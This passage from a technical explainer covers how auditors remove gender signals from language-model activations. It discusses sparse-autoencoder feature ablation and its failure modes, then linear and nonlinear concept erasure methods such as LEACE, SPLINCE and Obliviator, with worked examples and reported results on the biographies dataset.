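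This comparison can also understate the problem, because a probe on the reconstruction loses no accuracy if gender is present in both the reconstruction and the error. An auditor should also train a gender probe on the error *ε* alone, within each occupation. If this probe beats chance, no choice of features to ablate will remove gender completely.

The error terms don't always contain a usable copy of the signal, though. In the grammar experiments, ablating a few features destroyed the model's verb agreement even with every error term left in place. But the rest of the model stayed fixed, so it could use only the information it had already learned to use. A new classifier trained on the same activations could learn to use the error terms.

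A high share of explained variance is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features were known. In the conference version, three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Rare features are especially likely to be missing. Muhamed and colleagues cite an estimate that an SAE may need a dictionary of a billion features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion words or word fragments.

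### Split features

Even when the error is negligible, gender can be spread over features that an auditor doesn't recognize as gender. In a large dictionary, a general concept often splits into several narrower ones. If most nurses in the training text are women, there might be one feature for "she" in medical writing and another for "she" everywhere else. An auditor who ablates only the feature that best predicts gender overall would probably remove the general one and leave the medical one, which is most active for nurses.

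Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting on a task with known answers: identifying a word's first letter. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, "starts with L" had split into two features, one for upper case and one for lower case. To detect splits, they applied sparse probing to SAE features instead of neurons. They counted an extra feature as part of the split if adding it raised the probe's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines false alarms and misses) by more than 0.03. An auditor with gender labels can use the same procedure to find the features that improve the probe, and ablate them all after checking what else each one represents.

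### Absorbed features

Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature looks correctly labelled. SAE training penalizes activating more features at once. The word "short" always starts with S, so an accurate description would activate both a "short" feature and a "starts with S" feature. The SAE can still reconstruct its input perfectly with only one of them active by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature. The general "starts with S" feature then stays at zero on that word.

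Chanin and colleagues found absorption in an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B. Its "starts with S" feature had an F1 score of 0.81, yet it was inactive on "short". The "short" feature pointed about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the general feature did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling of the word. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

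Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which the specific feature never occurs without the general one. "Actress" and "alumna" fit, since both imply a woman. "Nurse" doesn't strictly fit, because some nurses in real text are men. If every nurse in the training text were a woman, the "nurse" feature could absorb the female direction too, and the "female" feature would be zero for all nurses. A narrower feature for nurses whom the text calls "she" would meet the requirement.

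Ablating the "female" feature then changes nothing in those nurses' biographies, because it was already zero there. Someone reviewing features for SHIFT would also see a feature that responds to nursing and would have good reason to keep it.

Absorption occurs in passages where a feature should be active and isn't, so reading the passages that activate the feature most won't reveal it. The auditor has to look for biographies that a probe correctly identifies as a woman's even though every known gender feature is zero. Ablating the other features on those biographies shows which ones supply the missing signal. Chanin and colleagues count a case as absorption only if one feature clearly dominates and the general features are completely inactive. They say this criterion probably makes their measured rates too low, since several features can share the absorbed direction.

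### Merged features

Absorption becomes more common as dictionaries get wider, but narrow dictionaries have a different fault, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. When an SAE is too narrow to represent two correlated features separately, it can mix part of one into its representation of the other, because the mixture gives a lower average reconstruction error than either feature alone.

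One experiment trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with room for only one feature on data that contained two. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the learned direction included it at about a quarter of the first one's strength. When the features were only more likely to occur together, a strong sparsity penalty prevented this mixing. When they tended to exclude each other, the learned direction included a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't prevent this. An SAE with room for both features learned them correctly.

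To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained SAEs, continued training, and checked how far the original features' directions moved along the new ones. They compared this with movement along random directions. Across widths from 128 to 65,536 features, hedging was much worse in the narrow SAEs, but every SAE showed some.

Suppose the directions for gender and nursing are orthogonal, and a narrow dictionary has a single feature that points four parts towards gender and one part towards nursing. An auditor labels this feature "gender" and subtracts the component along it from the representations of two equally qualified nurses' biographies.

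| | Strength of gender | Strength of nursing |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse, before | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Male nurse, before | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Female nurse, after | −0.18 | 0.71 |
| Male nurse, after | −0.24 | 0.94 |

The ablation reduces the gap along the gender direction from 1 to 0.06, but it also creates a gap of 0.24 along the nursing direction, where the nurses had been equal. A classifier that uses only the nursing direction would now score the woman lower, and a probe could read gender from a direction that had contained no gender information. The auditor could notice this if a true-positive-rate gap changes sign after the ablation, or if a gender probe still succeeds within a single occupation.

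### Features with several meanings

Some SAE features are polysemantic, like the neurons they are meant to replace. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) listed the 80 most active units for each of several concepts and counted how many appeared on every list. For four parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the share was about 38% for neurons and about 18% for the features of a 16,000-feature SAE. It was lower still for a larger SAE. The count probably overstates the problem, since a feature that is strongly active on all text would appear on every list even if it didn't represent several distinct concepts.

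Shared features don't always respond to each concept in the same way. One might be strongly active on "she" and weakly active on nursing vocabulary. Setting it to zero removes both. Fereidouni and colleagues instead reduce a feature according to how likely its current value is to come from the unwanted concept:

new activation = old activation × (1 − probability of the concept, given the old activation).

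The method reduces a value in proportion to the probability that it indicates gender. A value of 6 with a 90% probability becomes 0.6. A value of 2 with a 20% probability becomes 1.6, so most of the nursing signal remains. The method leaves a value unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from what is typical for the unwanted concept.

In 38 of 40 comparisons, this partial suppression removed the target concept more selectively when applied to SAE features than to ordinary neurons. Setting units to zero favoured the SAE features in only 19, about what chance would produce. SHIFT sets features to zero, so it may lose much of the advantage of using an SAE. But partial suppression requires labelled examples of the unwanted concept to estimate the probabilities, and SHIFT was designed to avoid needing them. Partial suppression also deliberately leaves some of the signal behind, so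 an auditor who uses it still has to run a probe afterwards.

### Copies and compensation

An auditor can also ablate the right feature in the wrong place. In the first-letter experiments, ablating features at the word itself had little effect after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues explain that attention had by then moved the letter information to the final position, where the model gives its answer. Attention can similarly copy the gender information in "she" to other words in a biography. A classifier that averages activations over all the words will include every copy, so the auditor has to ablate at every word and test the average that the classifier receives.

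Copies can also mislead an auditor who tests features one at a time. If two features each carry enough gender information to produce the whole gap, ablating either one alone changes nothing, so both look harmless. The auditor sees the effect only by ablating both. When two features instead process the same signal in sequence, ablating either one removes most of the gap.

In the replication in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, the embedding features and the later ones look more like steps in a sequence. Ablating both sets together raised worst-group accuracy by 51.6 points, far less than the 82-point sum of their separate gains. Accuracy can't go above 100%, which explains part of the shortfall, but most of it probably reflects one signal passing through both sets.

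Later layers can also compensate for an ablation without any retraining. One reason is that language models usually rescale the activation vector to a standard length before each layer processes it. For example, a vector might have a strong gender component of 3, a weaker gender component of 0.5, and a remainder of length 4, all at right angles to each other. Its total length is 5.02, so rescaling it to length 1 gives the weaker component a strength of about 0.10. If the auditor removes the strong component, the total length falls to 4.03 and the weaker component rises to 0.12 after rescaling, so the ablation amplifies the gender signal it missed by about 25%.

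A later component may also change its output when its usual input disappears. To measure the combined effect, the auditor runs the ablation once with all later components held at their original outputs and once with them recomputing as usual. If the gender gap falls by 1.0 in the first run and by 0.4 in the second, the later layers have restored 0.6 of the 1.0 that the ablation removed.

SHIFT's accuracy was measured while the model recomputed as usual after the ablation, so the figures already include any compensation. Any compensation was too weak to undo the repair for professors and nurses. Other ablations have had worse results. One by Shan and Mueller increased education bias, though losing useful features explains that result at least as well as compensation does.

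### Are SAEs the right tool for a known concept?

Faults like these have led some researchers to ask whether SAEs are worth using for a concept that can be named in advance, such as gender. The alternative is a linear probe trained on labelled examples, or a direction taken from such a probe.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with standard methods on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including under conditions that might favour SAEs, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. The companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how promising early results for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers found a stronger baseline.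 The paper also notes that SHIFT and similar successful studies each examine a single example, with baselines of varying rigour.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected probes on SAE features to do better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. They trained the probes on one set of harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The ordinary probe reached an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes on single SAE features did worse, and probes on five or more features came close but still transferred less well. Training the SAEs further on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The team announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower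 priority, partly because of these results and partly because other groups had reported similar ones.

Marks replied that these experiments test the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that transfer better, and that the fairer test is whether a person can use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may use. He considered SHIFT impressive because it can remove a known bias without labelled examples that separate gender from profession, but conceded that the success of simply deleting gendered words made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks. Another commenter doubted that the problem arises in practice, since anyone prepared to put that much effort into interpretability could collect labels instead.

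Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, try to reconcile the two sides. They accept that SAEs may be worse at acting on known concepts, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. But they argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, because a dictionary supplies a list of candidates that nobody had to think of beforehand. They name fairness audits as one use. Mistakes also matter less in discovery. If a feature suggests that some kind of phrase affects a classifier's decisions, the researcher can check this by labeling the texts for that phrase, without relying on the feature again.

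The DeepMind team found that an SAE feature for question marks was among the best at separating their harmless examples from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before comparing the probes, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple methods can also find such accidental patterns.

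The negative results give a bias auditor strong reason to check for remaining gender information with an ordinary probe on the full activations. Gender features that are all zero show only that the auditor ablated them. The negative results are weaker evidence about removal, because detecting a concept is a different task from deleting it without damaging others. Still, an auditor with good gender labels should at least compare SHIFT with removing a direction estimated from those labels.

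The reply by Peng and colleagues supports using an SAE earlier in the audit, to list proxies that nobody thought to test, such as "husband" or a women's college. The auditor would then label biographies for each proxy and measure its effect on the classifier. An SAE feature that misses half the mentions of husbands would be a poor tool for removing them, but it could still add "husband" to the list.

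Marks's argument is stronger for race, where labels are scarce, than for gender in the biographies, where labels can be taken from pronouns. But existing dictionaries represented race badly in both the hospital notes and the mortgage model.

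## Removing the signal by linear concept erasure

Linear concept erasure removes a protected attribute from activations without a dictionary, so nobody has to read features and decide which ones to keep. The auditor supplies the activations and an attribute label for each person. The method uses them to compute a map that changes the activations so that no linear classifier can predict the attribute from them. The main disadvantage compared with SHIFT is the need for labels, but only to compute the map. The builder can then apply the map to everyone, including people whose gender or race is unrecorded.

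### Deleting one direction at a time

Training a linear probe to predict gender and deleting the direction it uses rarely erases gender in one step. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations with variances 4 and 1. Half the biographies are women's, coded +1, and half are men's, coded −1. The covariance of the activations with this code is (0.6, 0.4), so, measured from the overall mean, the women's average is (0.6, 0.4) and the men's is (−0.6, −0.4).

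A least-squares probe divides each covariance by the corresponding variance, which gives weights of (0.15, 0.4). Removing the component along that direction moves the women's average to (0.39, −0.15) and the men's to (−0.39, 0.15). The two averages still differ, so a second probe can predict gender.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, repeats these two steps until a linear probe fails. In the example, the second round deletes the only dimension left, along with everything else the layer represented. Real layers have more dimensions, but the losses can still be large. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues used INLP to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a probe still did better than always guessing the most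 common part of speech.

R-LACE (2022) limits the damage by fixing in advance how many directions it may delete. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as an adversarial game between a linear predictor of the attribute and a projection trained at the same time to defeat that predictor. R-LACE deletes far fewer directions than INLP, but it relies on a gradual search that may stop before erasure is complete.

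### When no linear predictor beats a constant

Belrose and colleagues replaced the search with a formula. Activations are linearly guarded when no linear predictor of the attribute does better than a constant guess, and they proved that this is true exactly when every group has the same mean activation.

If women and men have the same mean activation, no linear predictor of gender has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, provided the loss is convex, as squared error and the usual logistic loss are. Replacing each person's prediction with the average prediction for their gender can't increase the average loss, because with a convex loss, the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. Since the predictor is linear, each group's average prediction is also the prediction at the group's mean activation. The means are equal, so the replacement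 gives everyone the same prediction.

Now suppose the means differ. Start a logistic regression at the best constant guess, with every weight at zero. The rate at which the loss changes as the weights move away from zero is proportional to minus the covariance between the activations and gender. With the ±1 coding, that covariance is

2*q*(1 − *q*) × (women's mean − men's mean),

where *q* is the share of women. If the means differ, it isn't zero, so a small step along it reduces the loss and the constant was not the best predictor. Linear guardedness, equal means and zero covariance are therefore the same condition.

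The guarantee applies to average loss, which isn't the same as accuracy. For example, an activation could be 0 for every man, 1 for 90% of women and −9 for the other 10%. Both groups would have a mean of 0, so a logistic regression trained on it would give it no weight. Yet labelling everyone above 0.5 a woman would be right 95% of the time if the groups were equal in size. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AUROC, which can be above chance for a linear score even when the means are equal.

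### Finding the smallest edit

Let *c* be the covariance of the activations with the attribute. If the auditor multiplies the activations by a matrix *A*, their covariance with the attribute becomes *Ac*. Any matrix that sends *c* to zero will therefore do, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the one that changes the activations least, as measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. The map is

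r(x) = x − S^(1/2) P S^(−1/2) (x − mean),

where S is the covariance matrix of the activations and P projects onto the direction of S^(−1/2) *c*. Multiplying by S^(−1/2) is called whitening. It rescales the activations so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. (If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.)

Whitening makes the edit smallest because in whitened coordinates "uncorrelated" and "at right angles" mean the same thing. Each original activation is a weighted sum of whitened ones. To find the closest replacement that is uncorrelated with gender, the auditor splits the weights into a part along the whitened covariance direction and a part at right angles to it, then drops the first part. Keeping any of the first part would leave some covariance with gender, and changing the second would enlarge the edit for no benefit. This works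 for each activation separately, so the map stays optimal even if the auditor cares more about some activations than others.

In the two-dimensional example, S^(1/2) multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and leaves the second alone, and S^(−1/2) halves the first. The covariance (0.6, 0.4) becomes (0.3, 0.4) after whitening, and scaling this to length 1 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Take a biography whose activation lies at (2, 1) from the mean:

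1. Whitening moves it to (1, 1).
2. Its component along (0.6, 0.8) has length 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, which as a vector is (0.84, 1.12).
3. Undoing the whitening turns that vector into (1.68, 1.12).
4. Subtracting it from (2, 1) leaves (0.32, −0.12).

We can check the covariance by applying the same steps to (0.6, 0.4). Whitening gives (0.3, 0.4), which lies along the erased direction. Undoing the whitening returns (0.6, 0.4), and subtracting this from the original vector leaves (0, 0), so after erasure the women's and men's averages both equal the overall mean.

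Two earlier methods, spectral attribute removal (SAL) and mean projection, also make the means equal, but they remove the component along (0.6, 0.4) by orthogonal projection, without whitening. In the example, their average squared edit is 3.08, compared with 2.08 for LEACE.

When the attribute has two values, LEACE uses both of the directions an auditor might otherwise have to choose between. It uses the weights of the least-squares probe, (0.15, 0.4), to calculate how much to subtract, and it subtracts along the difference of means, (0.6, 0.4). At (2, 1), the weights give 0.15 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. At the women's average they give 0.25, so LEACE subtracts 0.7 / 0.25 = 2.8 times (0.6, 0.4), which is the (1.68, 1.12) from step 3. But the difference of means also includes legitimate features that differ between the groups, so even the smallest possible edit changes those features.

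### The biographies in BERT

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the biographies dataset, using the last layer of a frozen BERT model. They trained logistic regressions to recover gender after applying each erasure method. Only LEACE reduced their accuracy to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about 100 times faster.

Profession accuracy and true-positive-rate gaps are available only for LEACE. The overall gap is the root mean square of the gaps in each profession, so large gaps count for more than small ones.

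| | Profession accuracy | Gap between women and men | Correlation of gap with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 | 0.867 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 | 0.392 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 | not reported |

The paper doesn't make entirely clear which classifier produced the middle row. It first describes fitting the classifier to the erased activations, but then reports refitting as a separate step with different results. The middle row most likely shows the original classifier applied to erased activations.

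On that reading, erasure more than halves the gap and lowers accuracy by two points. Refitting then undoes about two thirds of the reduction in the gap, leaving it only a fifth smaller than it was originally. This happens even though a linear probe trained on the refitted classifier's inputs, with all occupations together, can't recover gender. Gender may still be readable within a single occupation. Orgad and colleagues also saw bias return after retraining, but gender had remained readable in their activations.

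These are 2023 results from one layer of an old and fairly small model. Later tests have mostly varied how strongly gender is associated with occupation, or tried to recover gender with nonlinear probes.

### One layer or all of them

If the occupation classifier is linear and takes the average of the last layer's activations as input, the simplest choice is to erase gender from that average. The guarantee then applies to the classifier's exact input and also covers any copies of the gender signal at other words.

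Erasing gender from one layer doesn't guarantee that it stays erased in later ones. Equalizing the means leaves nonlinear traces of gender, such as a difference in spread, which the next layer can turn into a difference in means. An auditor who wants to stop the language model itself from using gender must therefore erase at every layer. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. They fit and apply an erasure map at the first layer, run the erased activations through the next layer, fit the second map to the output, and continue to the last layer. Fitting all the maps on the original model and applying them together may fail, because each edit changes what later layers receive. Storing the intermediate activations took up to 500 GB in their experiments. Recomputing them saves this space, but the computing time then grows with the square of the number of layers.

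Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, erased the speaker's gender from two speech recognition models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, and trained probes on each layer's input and output. Linear probes on the erased inputs did little better than chance, but in the early layers, probes on the outputs recovered gender almost completely. All but the last two layers restored it. Nonlinear probes also found gender in the erased inputs, especially in the early layers. An auditor who erases a signal from a model should therefore probe the next layer's output as well as the edited activations.

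Erasure had little effect on Wav2Vec2's transcription, raising its word error rate from 2.76% to 2.77% on audiobook recordings and from 23.96% to 24.18% on a second dataset. HuBERT made 40% more errors on the audiobooks, with its rate rising from 2.07% to 2.90%, though Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect on transcription as slight.

The damage from erasure also depends on the attribute and the eraser. Erasing parts of speech from the language model LLaMA-7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting random directions left the loss at 0.69. The SAL result is worse than the 2.90 expected from a model that uses only the frequency of each word fragment. LEACE did comparable damage to some other models, raising the loss of Pythia-6.9B from 0.64 to 3.57, compared with a frequency-only loss of 2.66. Erasing gender should do less damage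 because grammar matters far more than gender for predicting the next word, but an auditor would have to measure it.

An eraser that removes more than the attribute can also mislead an auditor about where a model uses that attribute. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time, LEACE hardly affected the model's predictions until layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but because it had deleted hundreds of dimensions, much of that effect may have been unrelated to parts of speech.

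### How many examples, and which ones

LEACE makes the groups' means exactly equal only in the data the auditor uses to fit it. A probe trained and tested on that same data must score at chance, so its score is not evidence that the erasure works on new biographies. Work by He and colleagues shows that when the original signal is strong, the remaining squared difference between the groups' true means, measured in whitened coordinates, grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples.

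With equal groups, a rough calculation puts that squared difference at four times the ratio. For the 768 dimensions of BERT, and assuming normally distributed activations, this gives:

| Biographies used to fit LEACE | Remaining difference, in standard deviations | Best AUROC of a linear gender probe on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 400,000 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

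The last column is an upper limit that a probe could reach only with unlimited training data. A model with 3,072 dimensions would need four times as many biographies for the same protection. The complete biographies dataset is large enough for BERT, but a hospital or employer with a few thousand labelled records may not have nearly enough. The auditor should fit the eraser on one part of the data, train the probe on a second and test it on a third.

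The mix of examples matters as much as the number. SHIFT's training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so the gender and profession labels always coincide, and their covariances with the activations are identical up to sign. LEACE would therefore remove all linear information about profession along with gender. To avoid this, linear erasure needs at least some female professors or male nurses. More generally, if the fitting data exaggerates the association between gender and occupation, the difference between the male and female means will contain more occupational information than it should, which the eraser will delete.

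### Refitting, and keeping the task's covariance

Guardedness determines which directions an eraser must delete, but not how it transforms the rest. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, use that freedom to preserve information the task needs. Like LEACE, their method, SPLINCE (called SPLICE in an early version), reduces the covariance with gender to zero, but it also keeps the covariance with the task label unchanged. Of the maps that meet both conditions, it uses the one that changes the representations least. It needs occupation labels as well as gender labels, and it has no solution when the two covariances lie along the same line, as with the male professors and female nurses.

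Suppose the activations in the worked example have a covariance of (0.8, 0.2) with the label "nurse", which is also coded ±1 and split evenly between the two values. LEACE shrinks this covariance to (0.32, −0.12), while SPLINCE leaves it unchanged. The biography at (2, 1) equals 2 × (0.6, 0.4) + (0.8, 0.2), so SPLINCE removes the first term and moves the biography to (0.8, 0.2).

SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the nurse label but adds no information about it. The best linear predictor explains 20% of the variance in the label before erasure and 4% afterwards, whether the auditor uses LEACE or SPLINCE. SPLINCE keeps the covariance at its original size by stretching the one remaining dimension, including its noise. Its average squared edit is 10.4, five times that of LEACE. The contrast is extreme because no smaller edit is possible with only two dimensions, but Holstege and colleagues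 also list distortion as a limitation of the method.

If two projections delete the same directions, linear classifiers refitted after each one, with no penalty on large weights, provably make identical predictions. This is because an invertible linear map turns one set of erased activations into the other, and the refitted weights can compensate for that map. LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE delete the same directions, so an auditor who plans to refit in this way can use any of them.

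The choice of erasure method matters if the classifier isn't refitted, or is refitted with a penalty on large weights. In the example, SPLINCE leaves the surviving dimension about 2.4 times as large as LEACE does, so a classifier can use it with smaller weights and incur a smaller penalty. This may be why SPLINCE helped on the biographies. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognize professors and built training sets in which being a professor was increasingly correlated with being male. They erased gender, refitted with a penalty, and tested on data without the correlation. As the correlation in the training data grew stronger, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed LEACE and SAL on both average and worst-group accuracy. They ran three random seeds and have no theory that predicts when SPLINCE will do better.

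They also tested the case without refitting, using three Llama language models that continue sentences about people in different professions. Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The aim was to remove the effect of the first and keep that of the second. Before erasure, a one-unit rise in the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by between 3.6 and 4.0. All three erasers brought that factor to between 0.79 and 0.88, slightly past 1, at which the score would have no effect. The factor for the factual score varied much more:

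| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in every model, but in the two Llama 2 models it made the effect more than 50% larger than it was originally. Preserving a covariance therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's behaviour is preserved. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

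He and colleagues prove a further limit for occupation classifiers. When gender and occupation are associated, an eraser that equalizes the overall means across genders and keeps a linear occupation signal must leave gender linearly readable within at least one occupation. This limit applies to both SPLINCE and LEACE.

### Nonlinear erasers

A nonlinear classifier trained on linearly erased activations can still recover gender or race. For example, if an activation is 1 or −1 for men and 3 or −3 for women, in equal shares, both groups average 0, but squaring the activation reveals everyone's gender. Several groups have tried to prevent nonlinear recovery, although Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that preventing all of it without destroying the activations is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

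*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) stays closest to the linear methods. Its eraser, LEOPARD, is an orthogonal projection, but it is trained to match the whole distribution of activations across groups, not just the mean. LEOPARD requires no task labels.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, a method that trains a neural network to rewrite the activations. LEACE removes the covariance between the activations and gender. Obliviator instead uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that sums the squared covariances between a large set of nonlinear functions of the activations and another of gender. With suitable sets of functions, HSIC is zero only if the activations and gender are independent. Training lowers the HSIC between the new activations and gender while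 keeping it high between the new activations and the old ones, and between the new activations and the occupation labels if the auditor has them. Training takes many small rounds because a single round is likely to settle on a poor compromise between these goals.

Akbari and colleagues used several nonlinear probes to try to predict gender from the biographies after erasure, and reported the most accurate probe. After Obliviator, its accuracy was about the same as always guessing the more common gender. After the best competing method, its accuracy was 8 points above that baseline for a frozen BERT without occupation labels, and 14 points above it for a fine-tuned BERT with them. The comparison included INLP but not LEACE.

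Complete erasure made profession predictions less accurate. The loss was smaller when Obliviator could use occupation labels, and only mild when it used them on activations from DeepSeek's 7B model. Akbari and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the trade-off comes from what a particular model has learned and not necessarily from a real-world link between gender and occupation. That can be only partly right, because some loss is unavoidable when men and women in the data hold different occupations at different rates. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, 90% of the men are professors and the rest nurses, and 90% of the women are nurses and the rest professors. A classifier whose output is independent of gender must label the same share of both groups as professors. Whatever that share is, at least 40% of its answers are wrong. A better model can reduce the error rate only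 to that minimum.

The fitting data also affects how much accuracy is lost. Akbari and colleagues tested this on tweets, using dialect as a proxy for race and erasing it from activations used to classify each tweet as happy or sad. Erasure reduced accuracy more as they skewed the sample to strengthen the correlation between dialect and mood.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, claim a better trade-off than Obliviator on the biographies with BERT, even when only Obliviator has occupation labels. They train an encoder to compress each activation vector and a decoder to reconstruct it. The decoder also receives the person's gender, so the compressed vector doesn't need to contain it, and an HSIC penalty penalizes any dependence between the two. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the compressed vector is independent of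 gender, no other representation independent of gender retains more information about the original.

The proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else the activations represent. The biographies violate this assumption because gender and occupation are associated. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is idealized. When they gradually weakened it in a simulation, small violations caused small losses. The theorem also describes an ideal result that training may not reach, so the auditor still has to rely on probes.

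An auditor can also give their decoder the opposite gender to produce the activations that the same biography might have had if its subject were a man instead of a woman. The auditor could then feed both versions to the occupation classifier and compare the scores, as in a paired-input test, without choosing which words to swap. But if the decoder has learned that women's biographies contain more nursing vocabulary, changing the gender may also change the vocabulary.

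For a linear classifier that will be deployed unchanged, LEACE is easier to justify than either neural eraser. It is a single formula, and it keeps the edited activations in their original coordinates, so the existing classifier can still use them. A neural eraser produces compressed activations in new coordinates, and using them requires training and auditing a new classifier. Nonlinear erasure is easier to justify when a builder shares activations with teams whose classifiers the auditor will never see. Even then, if the auditor's probes fail to recover gender, other probes might still succeed.

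## Why a classifier can pass an erasure audit and stay biased

A classifier can still treat women and men differently after an auditor erases gender from its activations, even if a linear probe then predicts gender no better than a constant guess. One possible reason is that nonlinear methods can still detect gender in the activations. But a purely linear classifier can stay biased too, and in some cases the erasure itself makes a fair classifier biased.

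### Word embeddings with one direction removed

An early warning came from *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which examined two sets of word embeddings whose developers had reported large reductions in gender bias. Both teams measured a word's bias by its position along the direction from "she" to "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) edited finished embeddings, setting that position to zero for every word without an inherent gender. Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in the last coordinate, which users could discard.

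Gonen and Goldberg took the most biased words in the original embeddings and tested whether they could still recover each word's gender leaning from its debiased vector. In one test, an algorithm sorted 500 female-leaning and 500 male-leaning words into two clusters without gender labels. In another, a nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the leaning of 4,000 others. They also counted the male-leaning words among each profession's nearest neighbours and correlated that count with the profession's original bias.

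| Test | Edited embeddings, before | Edited embeddings, after | Ordinary training | Debiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Removing one direction changes how a word relates to a few explicitly gendered words and leaves most other distances nearly unchanged. Gonen and Goldberg argue that discrimination is likely to arise from these remaining associations. A program that screens job applications can learn to prefer one set of stereotyped words over another without using "he" or "she".

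The percentages come from extreme words. Some, such as "bra" and "breastfeeding", are obviously connected to one sex, so the results would probably be weaker for ordinary vocabulary. The two debiasing methods are also far from achieving linear guardedness. The clustering algorithm separates its two clusters with a flat boundary, so a linear classifier could have recovered the bias of the edited embeddings with at least 92.5% accuracy. The developers missed this because they measured success along the same direction they had removed.

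### Probes that pick up the task

Instead of choosing the direction by hand, an auditor can train a probe to find it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that the probe may find the wrong direction even under ideal conditions. In the paper's setting, one part of the activations contains only occupation and another contains only gender, and the gender part separates women from men perfectly. The probe could therefore ignore occupation, but it may still use it if it is trained to maximize the margin between the groups. Logistic regression approaches the same maximum-margin solution after long training on separable data.

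For example, let the first coordinate represent occupation, with positive values for nurses, and let the second represent gender. Suppose the woman and man who are hardest to tell apart are at (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). A boundary based on gender alone is 1 unit from each. Tilting it to use occupation as well increases that distance to 1.12, so the probe gives occupation half as much weight as gender.

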